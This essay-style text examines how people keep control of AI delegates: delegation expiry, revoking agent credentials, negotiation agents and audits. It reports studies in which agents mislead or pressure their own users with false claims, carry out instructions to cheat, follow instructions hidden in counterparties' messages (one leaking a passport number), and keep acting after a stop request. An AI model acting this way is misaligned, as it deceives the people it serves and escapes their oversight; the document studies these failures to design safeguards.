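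The difference probably depends on whom the inactive holders had been following. Suppose a delegate casts 34 of 100 votes and 20 people who follow someone else drop out. The delegate's share rises to 34 out of 80, or 42.5%. If the delegate casts 94 of 100 votes and 20 of its own followers drop out, its share falls to 74 out of 80, or 92.5%. An earlier reset had already removed DFINITY's inactive followers on policy questions, so the new rule had few left to remove. Participation on those questions fell to about 40% after that reset and later recovered to about 60%, so some people do come back, given time.

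### How long misrepresentation lasts

Suppose 10% of principals check their delegate's actions each month, and half of the misrepresented principals who check notice the misrepresentation and revoke. A misrepresented principal then has a 5% chance of revoking each month, and takes 20 months on average to do so (1 ÷ 0.05).

If delegations expire after six months, about 26% of misrepresented principals revoke before then (1 − 0.95⁶), and the other 74% remain misrepresented until their delegations expire. If none of them renews, misrepresentation lasts 5.3 months on average instead of 20.

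Unfortunately, people who haven't noticed anything wrong may well renew. If a share *s* of those whose delegation expires renew without looking, and the same thing happens every six months, the average becomes 5.3 ÷ (1 − 0.735*s*) months:

| Share who renew without looking | Average length of misrepresentation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 8.4 months |
| 80% | 12.9 months |
| 100% | 20 months |

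An effortless renewal button can therefore undo most of the benefit of expiry. But if renewal is harder, more people who are satisfied with their delegation will fail to renew it and lose their representation.

Suppose that of 1,000 principals, 900 have delegates that always vote as they wish and 100 have delegates that always do the opposite. All the delegations expire after six months. In the best case, none of the 100 renews, which prevents about 390 person-months of wrong votes over the next half-year, allowing for those who would have revoked anyway. But if 20% of the 900 satisfied principals forget to renew and take three months to notice, they lose 540 person-months of correct votes.

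The two numbers can be compared because replacing a wrong vote with an abstention shifts the result as much as replacing a correct one. On these invented figures, expiry does more harm than good if over 14% of satisfied people forget to renew. Expiry would look better if more delegates were bad or if the bad ones did their damage on the most important votes, and worse if most delegates were wrong only now and then, which is more likely.

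A shorter period isn't necessarily safer. If delegations expire after three months, misrepresentation lasts less than three months in the best case, but satisfied people have twice as many chances to forget to renew as they would with a six-month period. After a few rounds, they will probably renew without reading.

### What happens after expiry

Organisations that let delegations lapse also have to decide what happens to the votes those delegations covered. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the votes to pass. Sixty members support it, 25 oppose it, and the delegations of another 15 have lapsed.

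| Treatment of the 15 lapsed votes | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the total | 60 of 85 (71%) | Passes |
| Kept in the total without voting | 60 of 100 (60%) | Fails |
| Given to a default delegate who votes yes | 75 of 100 (75%) | Passes |
| Given to a default delegate who votes no | 60 of 100 (60%) | Fails |

Leaving lapsed votes out of the total, as the Internet Computer does, gives more weight to everyone who is still active. Keeping them in, as its critics prefer, gives not voting the same effect as voting no, which protects the status quo. It also makes a takeover more expensive, because a majority requires more votes. On the Internet Computer in March 2025, a majority would have been about 249 million votes with the lapsed votes included, compared with 195 million without them.

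Cardano lets token holders choose one of two standing positions instead of a representative. *Always abstain* excludes their tokens from the calculation. *Always no confidence* counts them as a no on every ordinary proposal and a yes on any motion of no confidence in the current leadership. DRepTalk says that holders have placed a large amount of voting power in these two options and can leave them at any time. Expiry doesn't move anyone into them, but they suggest that principals should be able to say in advance what happens to their vote if they stop responding.

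A default delegate keeps turnout up but receives the votes of everyone who forgets. This would be particularly bad with AI delegates. If the default agent runs on the most common model, the least attentive people will all have the same delegate, and they are the least likely to notice when it misrepresents them.

Abstention is the safer fallback for the housing co-operative, so long as Ana gets a warning first and can restore her delegation immediately. With the warning, the co-operative could show her three of the agent's recent votes, including one the agent was unsure about, and ask whether she agrees with them before offering to renew. Reviewing them takes a few minutes and gives her a chance to catch a mistake she would miss if she saw only a renewal button. The co-operative should also spread its members' renewal dates over the year. A single deadline could remove a large block of votes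 just before an important decision, and somebody could time a proposal to exploit this.

Some events justify letting a delegation expire early. If Arbitrum's loan had lapsed as soon as software replaced the human voters, the DAO would have had to decide at once whether it wanted AI delegates. Ana might likewise want her delegation to lapse when the supplier replaces the underlying model, at least until she has repeated her check with held-back answers.

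The principal also has to renew the delegation herself. An agent with access to her accounts could renew it for her, and a helpful one might do so without being asked.

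## Making a revocation take effect on a software agent

In a voting system, a revocation changes one entry in a table. If Ana takes her vote back from Ben before the count, the software credits it to her, and Ben doesn't have to do anything. An AI delegate that acts outside the voting system is harder to stop. Even after Ana deletes the app from her phone, the delegate may still have her passwords, other agents it started may still be running, and the people it told may still believe that it speaks for her.

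### Ana's benefits appeal

Suppose the council has stopped Ana's housing benefit because it believes she has a lodger. She tells her agent to appeal. The agent signs in to the council's website with her password, reads her email and collects her bank statements. It starts a second agent to sort the statements and a third, run by another company, to draft the legal argument. It also tells the council that it is acting for her.

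At ten on Tuesday morning, Ana reads the appeal and finds that the agent has told the council her brother lived with her for three months. He stayed for a weekend. She revokes the delegation, but a good deal can carry on without her:

| Part of the arrangement | What can happen after 10:00 | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | The agent treats "stop" as a pause | A stop order that doesn't go through the agent |
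| The agent's credentials | They still open her accounts | Cancelling them or letting them run out |
| The other agents | They keep working | Cancelling every credential that came from the first agent's |
| Requests under way | The council processes a form from 9:58 overnight | A second check before the council acts on it |
| The council's trust | It goes on accepting the agent's answers | Notice from Ana |
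| Her personal data | Two companies still have her bank statements | Deletion by each company |

If Ana types "stop working on my appeal" into the chat, the agent has to interpret her message. It might leave the other agents running or send the council one last letter. Event Horizon's users had a similar problem, because they could override their agents only by asking the agents. Ana needs to be able to stop the agent even if it ignores her, so she has to go to whoever issues its credentials.

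Stopping everything at once could also hurt her. If the form from 9:58 is a request for a later hearing, she may want the request to go ahead, and if her evidence is due on Friday, somebody still has to send it. A good stop button would put pending requests on hold and show her a list of them with any deadlines.

### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

Ana's agent signs in as Ana, so the council can't tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this *impersonation*. It uses the term *delegation* when the credential identifies both the person and the agent acting for her.

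The difference matters most when Ana wants to revoke the agent's access. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, describes the problem with impersonation: "You can't turn off the agent without turning off you." To shut the agent out, Ana has to change her password, sign out every device and sign in again herself.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. Ana first signs in with an identity provider, an organisation that confirms who she is, and registers her agent there. One credential describes her and another describes the agent. The third, which she signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it. The council verifies all this before it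 accepts a request. To stop the agent, Ana revokes the third credential, and her own sign-in still works.

The permissions should be narrow. South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce a rule like "read only the appeal folder", whereas "help with the appeal" needs interpretation. Ana could describe the limits in plain language and have a model translate them into rules for her to approve, though she might overlook a mistranslation. She should also have separate credentials for the appeal, her email and her shopping, so she can revoke one without losing the others.

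This design reduces privacy because the identity provider can see which services the agent visits, which could reveal a lot about someone claiming benefits. South and colleagues discuss alternatives that don't depend on a single provider, but these need extra work to handle revocation at scale.

The council can refuse a revoked agent only if it can recognise one. Many agents work through the user's own browser or phone, and Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services, warns that the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. He therefore recommends limiting the action as well. Before any consequential action, the council could ask Ana to confirm, and afterwards send her a receipt and give her a way to undo it. This works whether a person or a program is clicking, unless the agent can also read the messages that ask her to confirm.

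### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

A short-lived credential is simple to revoke because the issuer only has to stop renewing it. If the credential lasts 15 minutes and Ana revokes it just after a renewal, the agent can act for 15 more minutes.

With a *revocation list*, the credential lasts much longer, and the issuer publishes a list of the credentials it has cancelled. Suppose the issuer updates the list every hour and the council downloads it every hour. If Ana revokes just after an update, her revocation won't appear on the list for almost an hour. If the council downloaded the old list just before the new one was published, it won't find out for nearly another hour. The longest delay is the sum of the two intervals, or the remaining life of the credential if that is shorter.

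| Arrangement | Longest time the agent can keep acting |
|---|---|
| One-year credential, no list | 1 year |
| One-year credential, hourly list, hourly download | 2 hours |
| 15-minute credential, no list | 15 minutes |
| 15-minute credential, same list | 15 minutes |
| Council checks with the issuer before each action | Seconds |

These times are right only if the issuer acts on Ana's revocation at once. The two-hour figure also depends on the council always being able to download the list. If a download fails, the council must choose between accepting agents that may have lost their authority and rejecting every agent.

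Short lifetimes also have a drawback. If each credential lasts 15 minutes, an appeal that takes three weeks would need about 2,000 renewals, too many to ask Ana to approve. The agent therefore needs a second, longer-lasting credential to renew the short-lived ones, and the issuer must be able to cancel it. If the issuer is also the company that sells the agent, Ana depends on that company to carry out her decision to leave it. An independent identity provider would be a safer issuer.

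A revocation takes effect fastest if the council checks the permission at the moment of action. Loosemore recommends doing this for every consequential request. The service would check who runs the agent, whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. These checks take time and depend on the issuer being online, but an appeal involves only a few consequential requests. For routine reading, a credential that expires after 15 minutes is probably enough.

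Software can do a lot even in 15 minutes. An agent managing an advertising budget could make hundreds of changes in seconds, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online. The paper suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. If Ana's agent has permission for three submissions, it can make at most three before a late revocation takes effect, though even one may be too many if it withdraws her appeal.

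### When the agent has started other agents

When Ana revokes her delegation to Ben, who had passed her vote on to Clara, Clara loses the vote too, because the voting software recalculates the whole chain. In a chain of software agents, a revocation doesn't automatically reach the agents further down.

Under RFC 8693, an agent can exchange its credential for a narrower one to use with another service. The exchange does not tightly link the two credentials. The old one normally stays valid, and whether cancelling it also cancels the new one depends on how each organisation has built its system.

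Suppose Ana revokes her agent's authority at 10:00 and the agent's credential lasts until 10:15. At 10:14, the agent exchanges it at the drafting company's server, which hasn't received notice of the revocation and issues a credential for an hour. The drafting agent can then act until 11:14. In the worst case, the two lifetimes add up to 75 minutes. If no credential could outlast the one it came from, the drafting agent would also have to stop at 10:15.

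The drafting agent's credential may list the agents before it in the chain. But under the standard, this list is only informational, and a service must base its access decision on the current agent. So the council could see that the drafting agent got its authority from an agent Ana has revoked, but would still have to disregard this.

Some newer credentials let an agent make a narrower copy without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer doesn't know which copies exist. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". The identity provider can partly address this by sending a notice of each revocation to connected services, but only those that have joined the scheme receive it. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, goes further and proposes real-time cascading revocation. Darinor describes this as cancelling the first credential and every one derived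 from it, with a recommended credential lifetime of 15 minutes.

South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent. An agent without valid credentials may still be on the council's list of registered representatives, where somebody could reactivate it. If Ana has finished with the agent for good, she should have the council delete the registration as well.

### Standards work in 2026

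Most of the official work on these problems is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how organisations should revoke agents' keys and handle authority to act on someone's behalf. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback.

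The planned project would begin with agents that businesses run on their own systems. Agents that arrive from outside, as Ana's does at the council, may have to wait for a later stage.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is somewhat further along. One of its working groups has adopted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), that applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. The working group's version is called AIMS. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that the AIMS proposal was more comprehensive than other work but left important security questions open.

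Sweeney's proposal is also only a draft. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom. Until they have one, a council that accepts agents from several suppliers may have to handle each supplier's credentials differently.

### When the council may still rely on the agent

A principal can generally end an agent's authority at any time. But in common-law countries, the agent may keep *apparent authority*, which means that the principal must still answer for acts the other party reasonably believed she had authorised. South and colleagues explain that this rule saves people from having to investigate every agent they deal with. Apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has real authority, usually because somebody has told them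 it has ended.

If the agent gives up Ana's right to a hearing at 10:05 and the council doesn't learn of the revocation until noon, the council may be entitled to hold her to it. She should tell the council herself, keep proof of when she did, and then notify everyone else the agent contacted. A receipt for each of the agent's actions would make this much easier.

It is unclear how well this law fits software. The other party's belief normally has to rest on something the principal said or did, so the agent's own claim to speak for Ana may not be enough. Ana did give the agent her password, perhaps on a single screen she barely read, but it is unclear whether that amounts to telling the council that the agent could make admissions about her brother.

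Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for their AI agents. But Air Canada had put its own chatbot on its website, whereas Ana is a private person using another company's product, and she can't inspect how it works.

South and colleagues also discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. The Act offers some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent, if the agent gives them no reasonable way to correct it. In Ana's case, however, her own agent made the mistake. A benefits appeal may also depend more on the council's rules about representatives than on contract law.

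Better credentials could change what counts as a reasonable belief that an agent is authorised. A council that could have checked the agent's authority in a second, and didn't, has a weaker excuse for relying on it. But if the council did check, and an out-of-date list still showed the agent as authorised, its belief was reasonable. After revoking the agent, Ana might then remain responsible for its actions for roughly as long as the longest delay in the table, though courts may see it differently.

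### Undoing what the agent has already done

Revocation stops future acts at best. What Ana can do about past ones depends on what they were:

| Kind of act | Example from the appeal | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| She can withdraw it | A request the council hasn't processed | A receipt |
| She can reverse it at a cost | The statement about her brother | Her approval of factual claims |
| She can't undo it | Sending her bank statements to another company | Her approval each time |

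She can correct the statement about her brother, but the council may wonder which version to believe. The bank statements are a worse problem, because even if the drafting company deletes them, someone may already have read them.

An act can also become harder to undo over time. Ana can withdraw the form submitted at 9:58 until the council processes it, just as she can change a vote until the poll closes. Unless a deadline is urgent, the council could therefore hold any irreversible request from her agent for a day and notify her, so that she has time to revoke while it still helps.

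An opinion on Habermolt is among the easiest acts to withdraw, because the platform immediately recalculates the group's position without it. But correcting an agent's memory leaves its earlier opinions "stranded", as Low and colleagues put it, and the user has to find them herself. Agents have about 15 opinions each on average, so this could take a while.

Debates on Habermolt have no automatic end, so a mistaken opinion can keep counting for months after its author's agent has learned that it was wrong. Withdrawing the opinion may not remove all of its influence, because agents can read every opinion in a debate before they propose a common statement, and one of them may have based its proposal on the mistake.

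When users revoke an agent, the platform could show them everything it has submitted, grouped by subject, and let them withdraw a whole group at once. The platform shouldn't withdraw everything by default, because users may agree with most of the opinions.

### Leaving a supplier

Cancelling credentials stops the agents from collecting more of Ana's data, but two companies still have her bank statements, and the first agent's memory may contain notes about her finances. She can ask both companies to delete what they hold, but she should first download the record of what the agent told the council, since she will need it to correct the appeal. South recommends that a business shutting down an agent also transfer or shut down whatever the agent owns. For consumers, he mentions only that the user can delete the agent or revoke its permissions, so Ana has to get the copies deleted herself.

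She also has to find a replacement by Friday. A new agent won't have the dates, the documents or the argument so far. If her current agent also handles her email and shopping, she may put up with a bad appeal to keep that help.

Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that agents should be interoperable so that people don't get locked in to one, but they give no figures on how many people are locked in. South warns that suppliers are building incompatible identity systems. Ana might then have to authorise a new agent separately with the council, her bank and her email provider, even if she could transfer the old agent's memory to it.

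How easily she can move the memory depends on its form. Habermolt keeps it as ordinary text, which a user could copy into another agent. But a different model might interpret the same text differently, and the copy would include any mistakes, such as the incorrect record that her brother stayed for three months. If the supplier has instead fine-tuned a model on her choices, she probably can't take that model to a competitor.

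Giving a new agent Ana's general views may take less work than she expects. Park and colleagues' models kept most of their accuracy with only a fifth of each interview, so a short new interview might replace much of the old agent's information about her. It won't replace the case file, so Ana should keep the appeal's documents, deadlines and receipts in her own folder and give the agent access to it. A new agent, or a friend, can then take over before Friday.

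## Supervising a delegate that negotiates and makes commitments

Ana caught the false statement about her brother because she knew how long he had stayed. If the agent had instead agreed with the council that she would repay €80 a month, everything in its report could have been true, and she still couldn't have told whether the council would have accepted €40.

Checks designed for voting are little help in supervising an agent that negotiates. Ana can check her agent's vote by choosing from the same short list of options and comparing the two choices. She can't check a negotiation this way, because the terms depend on what the agent said and on what the other side was prepared to accept, which the other side doesn't reveal. Mistakes in a negotiation also do her more harm. A wrong vote seldom changes a result, but she bears the full cost of a bad agreement, which may bind her even after she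 revokes the agent's authority.

### A deal within the limit

Suppose the housing co-operative approves the new roof and sends an agent to bargain with a builder. The most the members would pay, their *reservation price*, is €60,000. The builder would accept €40,000 or more but opens at €66,000. After several rounds, the agent signs at €58,000.

| Final price | Within the limit? | Members' gain | Members' share of the total gain |
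|---|---|---|---|
| €61,000 | No | −€1,000 | None |
| €60,000 | Yes | €0 | 0% |
| **€58,000** | **Yes** | **€2,000** | **10%** |
| €50,000 | Yes | €10,000 | 50% |
| €42,000 | Yes | €18,000 | 90% |

The agent kept to its limit and can truthfully report that it got €8,000 off. But there was €20,000 to divide between the two sides (60,000 − 40,000), and the builder got €18,000 of it. The members can't see this because they don't know the builder's minimum. A competing quote would give them some idea. If another builder would do the same work for €51,000, the members have overpaid by at least €7,000.

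Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores agents by the share of a deal's gain that goes to their principal, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, bargained as buyers against a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but every model scored at or near zero. Telling the agents to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12.

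Microsoft also compared each step the models took with a simple, competent procedure, such as opening with a favourable price and conceding only after trying better options. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of purchases. The other three models mostly followed a sensible procedure but still got a poor price about 90% of the time, so a supervisor can't assume a deal is good because the log contains many offers and counteroffers.

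### Did people notice that they had a weaker agent?

The best evidence comes from a market with real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled with one another for a week and never went back to their principals for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. (One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.)

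Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less for the same item. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

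The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had made which deals, 17 of them preferred the Opus set and 11 preferred the Haiku set, a split that chance could easily produce.

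With only 28 people, the comparison could have missed a real preference. A few dollars on second-hand goods traded between colleagues are also easy to overlook, and people might examine a deal for a roof more closely. But these participants had the advantage of comparing four outcomes of the same bargaining, while an ordinary principal such as the co-operative will see only one.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes conflicting evidence from an experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote their agents' instructions themselves and outcomes varied more than when people bargained in person. Claude's interviews in Project Deal may have evened out some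 of the differences in how well people give instructions.

### Stronger agents, and agents that take the first offer

Selling with a weak agent seems to cost more than buying with one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did when facing a strong seller, while sellers with weaker agents took in 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did when facing a strong buyer. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages because the weak models included GPT-3.5, which was already old.

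A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, though. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But how the buyer and seller split the gain depended heavily on which company made the models. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model got only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. An agent that is good at buying may therefore be a poor choice for selling.

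The agents' instructions had an even larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain in how the gains were divided. A principal who would lose little by waiting should probably tell the agent so, which may help more than telling it to be tough.

Many agents accept a proposal without waiting for others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors. The first proposal an agent received won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may wait for more proposals.

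If the co-operative's agent behaves like this, a builder who replies in a second will beat a cheaper one who replies tomorrow. The members could have their software block any acceptance until three quotes arrive. This takes longer but lets them compare prices.

### Dishonesty that nobody quite asked for

An agent can also get a good deal by lying, and people may be more willing to benefit from a lie if they don't have to tell it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the simplest, 597 participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it.

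| How participants made their reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a 1 as a 6. Those who used the dial could ask for more profit without telling the machine to cheat. A second experiment, in which people chose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

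The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with today's agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a human or a machine, which was roughly the same share as with written rules. In a tax game, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they told human agents to declare.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Cheating fell most when the user's instructions included an explicit ban on the particular lie, but somebody has to write a new ban for each task. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates may be out of date.

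Suppose Ana moves out of a rented flat and tells her agent to get her whole deposit back. The agent tells the landlord that she had the carpets cleaned, which she didn't. If Ana is responsible only for what she explicitly asked for, she can profit from the agent's lies by giving it vague instructions. If she is responsible for everything the agent does, she bears the risk of behaviour she couldn't have predicted.

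It seems fairer to hold Ana responsible for what she could foresee, and for correcting a false claim once she learns of it. The supplier should also answer for how its agent handles such instructions. Human agents who refuse to lie protect the people they deal with, and a supplier that replaces them with more obedient software removes that protection. AI agents should therefore keep a record of their instructions and ask which factual claims they may make, so that neither Ana nor the supplier can later claim ignorance.

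### Limits and secrets

Ordinary software can enforce the co-operative's €60,000 limit by refusing to sign anything above it. This is worth doing, because one of the models in the test by Zhu and colleagues went over budget about 12% of the time. But a generous limit can also make an agent bargain less. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels, and buyers with large budgets tended to accept any price they could afford. (Some of this gap may be automatic, because a buyer with little money can only complete a purchase at a low price.)

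Agents also reveal their principals' limits. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 freely available models in simulated disputes and sales. All but one revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it, and disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80%. To measure the loss from disclosure, Liu used a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the gain a faithful agent could get. When it added one sentence stating its limit, it captured none. Liu programmed the other side to exploit any disclosure fully, which real opponents often fail to do.

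An agent can't reveal a spending limit it doesn't know, so the co-operative could give the real limit only to the software that signs the contract. It would tell the agent to accept any price up to €50,000 and to ask the members about anything higher. The members would then have to answer questions about prices between €50,000 and the real limit, and if they are slow, the builder may take another job.

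Other secrets are harder to withhold from the agent. If the builder learns that the old roof won't last the winter, the builder will raise the price, but an agent that doesn't know this won't know to offer a little more for an earlier start. Secrecy also makes it harder for a group to supervise its agent, because the members need to know the instructions, and any of them could tell the builder. The group could share the instructions only with a small committee and publish them after signing.

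The members can also list terms the agent may not concede, such as the ten-year guarantee. This kind of rule is easy to check but can block a good trade. If the builder would take €3,000 off the price for a five-year guarantee instead, and the members value the five lost years at €1,000, the rule costs them €2,000. They should save these rules for rights they would not sell at any likely price. Ana's right to a hearing fits that description better than a guarantee does.

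The software should enforce these rules too, especially after a change. In Liu's test, the simulated principal sometimes tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Liu tried a block on unauthorised agreements with one model, and it stopped nearly all of them. It did nothing to stop disclosures because it didn't inspect the agent's messages.

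### Approval before signing and time to withdraw

*Ratification* means that an agreement doesn't bind the principal until she approves it. People tend to approve routine requests without much scrutiny, but a roof contract is rare and expensive enough to justify an evening's review. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to measure how much a principal's involvement helps. In some, the agent worked from a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal.

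The agents that could consult a user got 13.7% more on average. About half of the improvement came from a conversation at the start. A user who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of these negotiations. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. The rate ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Passive users still faced such behaviour 8.6% of the time, so ratification may expose people who approve everything to being misled or pressured without giving them any benefit.

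The members should therefore see the builder's actual offer, copied by software, alongside the other quotes. If they see only the agent's summary, they may approve terms that nobody offered. Ratification takes time, and the builder may hold back a final concession until after the members vote. But it can also help the agent refuse further concessions, because the agent can truthfully say that it can't agree to more without a vote.

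A *cooling-off period* lets the principal withdraw after signing. It is useful only if she learns something in the meantime, so the members should use it to get another quote. Builders will charge more to cover the risk of withdrawal. If one customer in five withdraws and each withdrawal costs the builder €1,000, the other four must each pay €250 more. That is a good deal if the members discover that they have overpaid by €7,000, but a waste of money if they never check. Even if they withdraw, the builder still knows whatever the agent revealed.

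Ratification is usually better for large agreements because it burdens the other side less than a cancelled contract would. A cooling-off period suits purchases that can't wait for approval.

### When the other side has a better agent

Ana's landlord may be able to afford a much better agent than she can. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes unequal access to agents from differences in their quality and number. The number matters because a landlord with a hundred agents can dispute every deposit at once. Project Deal suggests that Ana may never realise she is losing, so she can't be expected to complain or switch agents.

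*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent for everyone and a rule that agents deal only with others of similar ability, and says neither is likely to be easy. Matching agents by ability would be hard in Ana's deposit dispute, because she can't choose a different landlord. It might not equalise results anyway, since the strongest models from different suppliers still divided the gains unequally in Liang and Xu's experiment.

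The case for a guaranteed minimum agent is stronger. Legal aid rests on a similar idea, that people shouldn't lose their rights because they can't afford someone to argue for them. A basic agent could at least prevent the worst results, such as accepting an agreement that leaves Ana worse off than no agreement. It needn't be expensive. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, to bargain for its principal. The model slightly outscored GPT-5.1 on average, though on the kinds of negotiation it had practised. Agents could also reduce some existing inequalities, for example by giving people more power against the large online platforms they depend on.

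But a minimum standard for agents doesn't stop richer people from buying better ones. In a bargain over price, every euro the landlord's agent wins comes from Ana, so she can fall behind even as her own agent improves. An agent that meets the minimum would protect her from disasters more reliably than it would get her an equal share.

Who runs the agent also matters. If the council supplies Ana's agent, she has to rely on her opponent's agent in a dispute with the council. An independent body could run the agent with public money, or people could get vouchers to spend on an approved supplier. Vouchers would also avoid putting everyone on one model, whose weaknesses landlords could learn and exploit. In Liu's test, models followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages 5% to 57% of the time, and one model sent out a passport number in response to a fake compliance check.

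Some people may treat Ana worse because she uses an agent. In the experiments in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled human offered an average of 3.2 points to opponents also labelled human and 2.5 to opponents labelled as a person's AI delegate. Disclosing that an agent is acting helps the other side check its authority, but it could also lower the offers made to the person it represents.

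More agents would also mean more disputes. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company began using AI to file them. Some of those objections were probably justified and would never have been filed without AI, but someone still has to answer them all.

When citizens deal with public bodies, reducing bargaining may help more than improving their agents. If the council published its repayment terms and offered the same terms to everyone with the same income and debt, Ana would know whether €80 a month was right, and a richer neighbour's agent couldn't negotiate a payment of €40.

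## Testing whether principals are in control

An auditor can test by experiment whether people notice misrepresentation, respond in time, and see their response take effect. Real control requires all three, and published terms, spending limits and revoke buttons don't prove that these conditions are met.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and 7,000 of them use AI delegates to vote on local proposals. The audit is only a proposal that combines methods researchers and airports already use for other purposes.

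| Test | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh interviews | Asks people how they would have voted, then compares | How many people their delegates misrepresent |
| Planted errors | Puts known mistakes in reports of practice votes | How many people notice, and how soon they respond |
| Revocation drills | Has people revoke a working delegate | When the delegate's last act takes place |
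| Recounts | Counts decisions again without delegated votes | Which decisions depended on delegates |

### Interviewing people afresh

The auditor picks 400 of the 7,000 principals at random and looks at ten recent votes by each principal's delegate. An interviewer explains each proposal, gives the main arguments on both sides, and asks how the principal would have wanted to vote. The interviewer shouldn't start from the delegate's stored notes, which may contain the misunderstanding the auditor is looking for. Neither the interviewer nor the principal should know how the delegate voted until the principal has answered, because people may go along with a choice already made in their name. The interviewer then reveals the delegate's vote and asks whether the principal rejects it.

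People who answer ten questions also have ten chances to make a careless mistake. If they answer 5% of questions carelessly, even a perfect delegate will seem to misrepresent 40% of principals at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The auditor should therefore ask again two weeks later, as in the check with held-back answers, and count only votes that a person rejects both times. If the mistakes are independent, this reduces the share of principals who wrongly appear misrepresented to about 2.5%.

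### What airports have learned from planted threats

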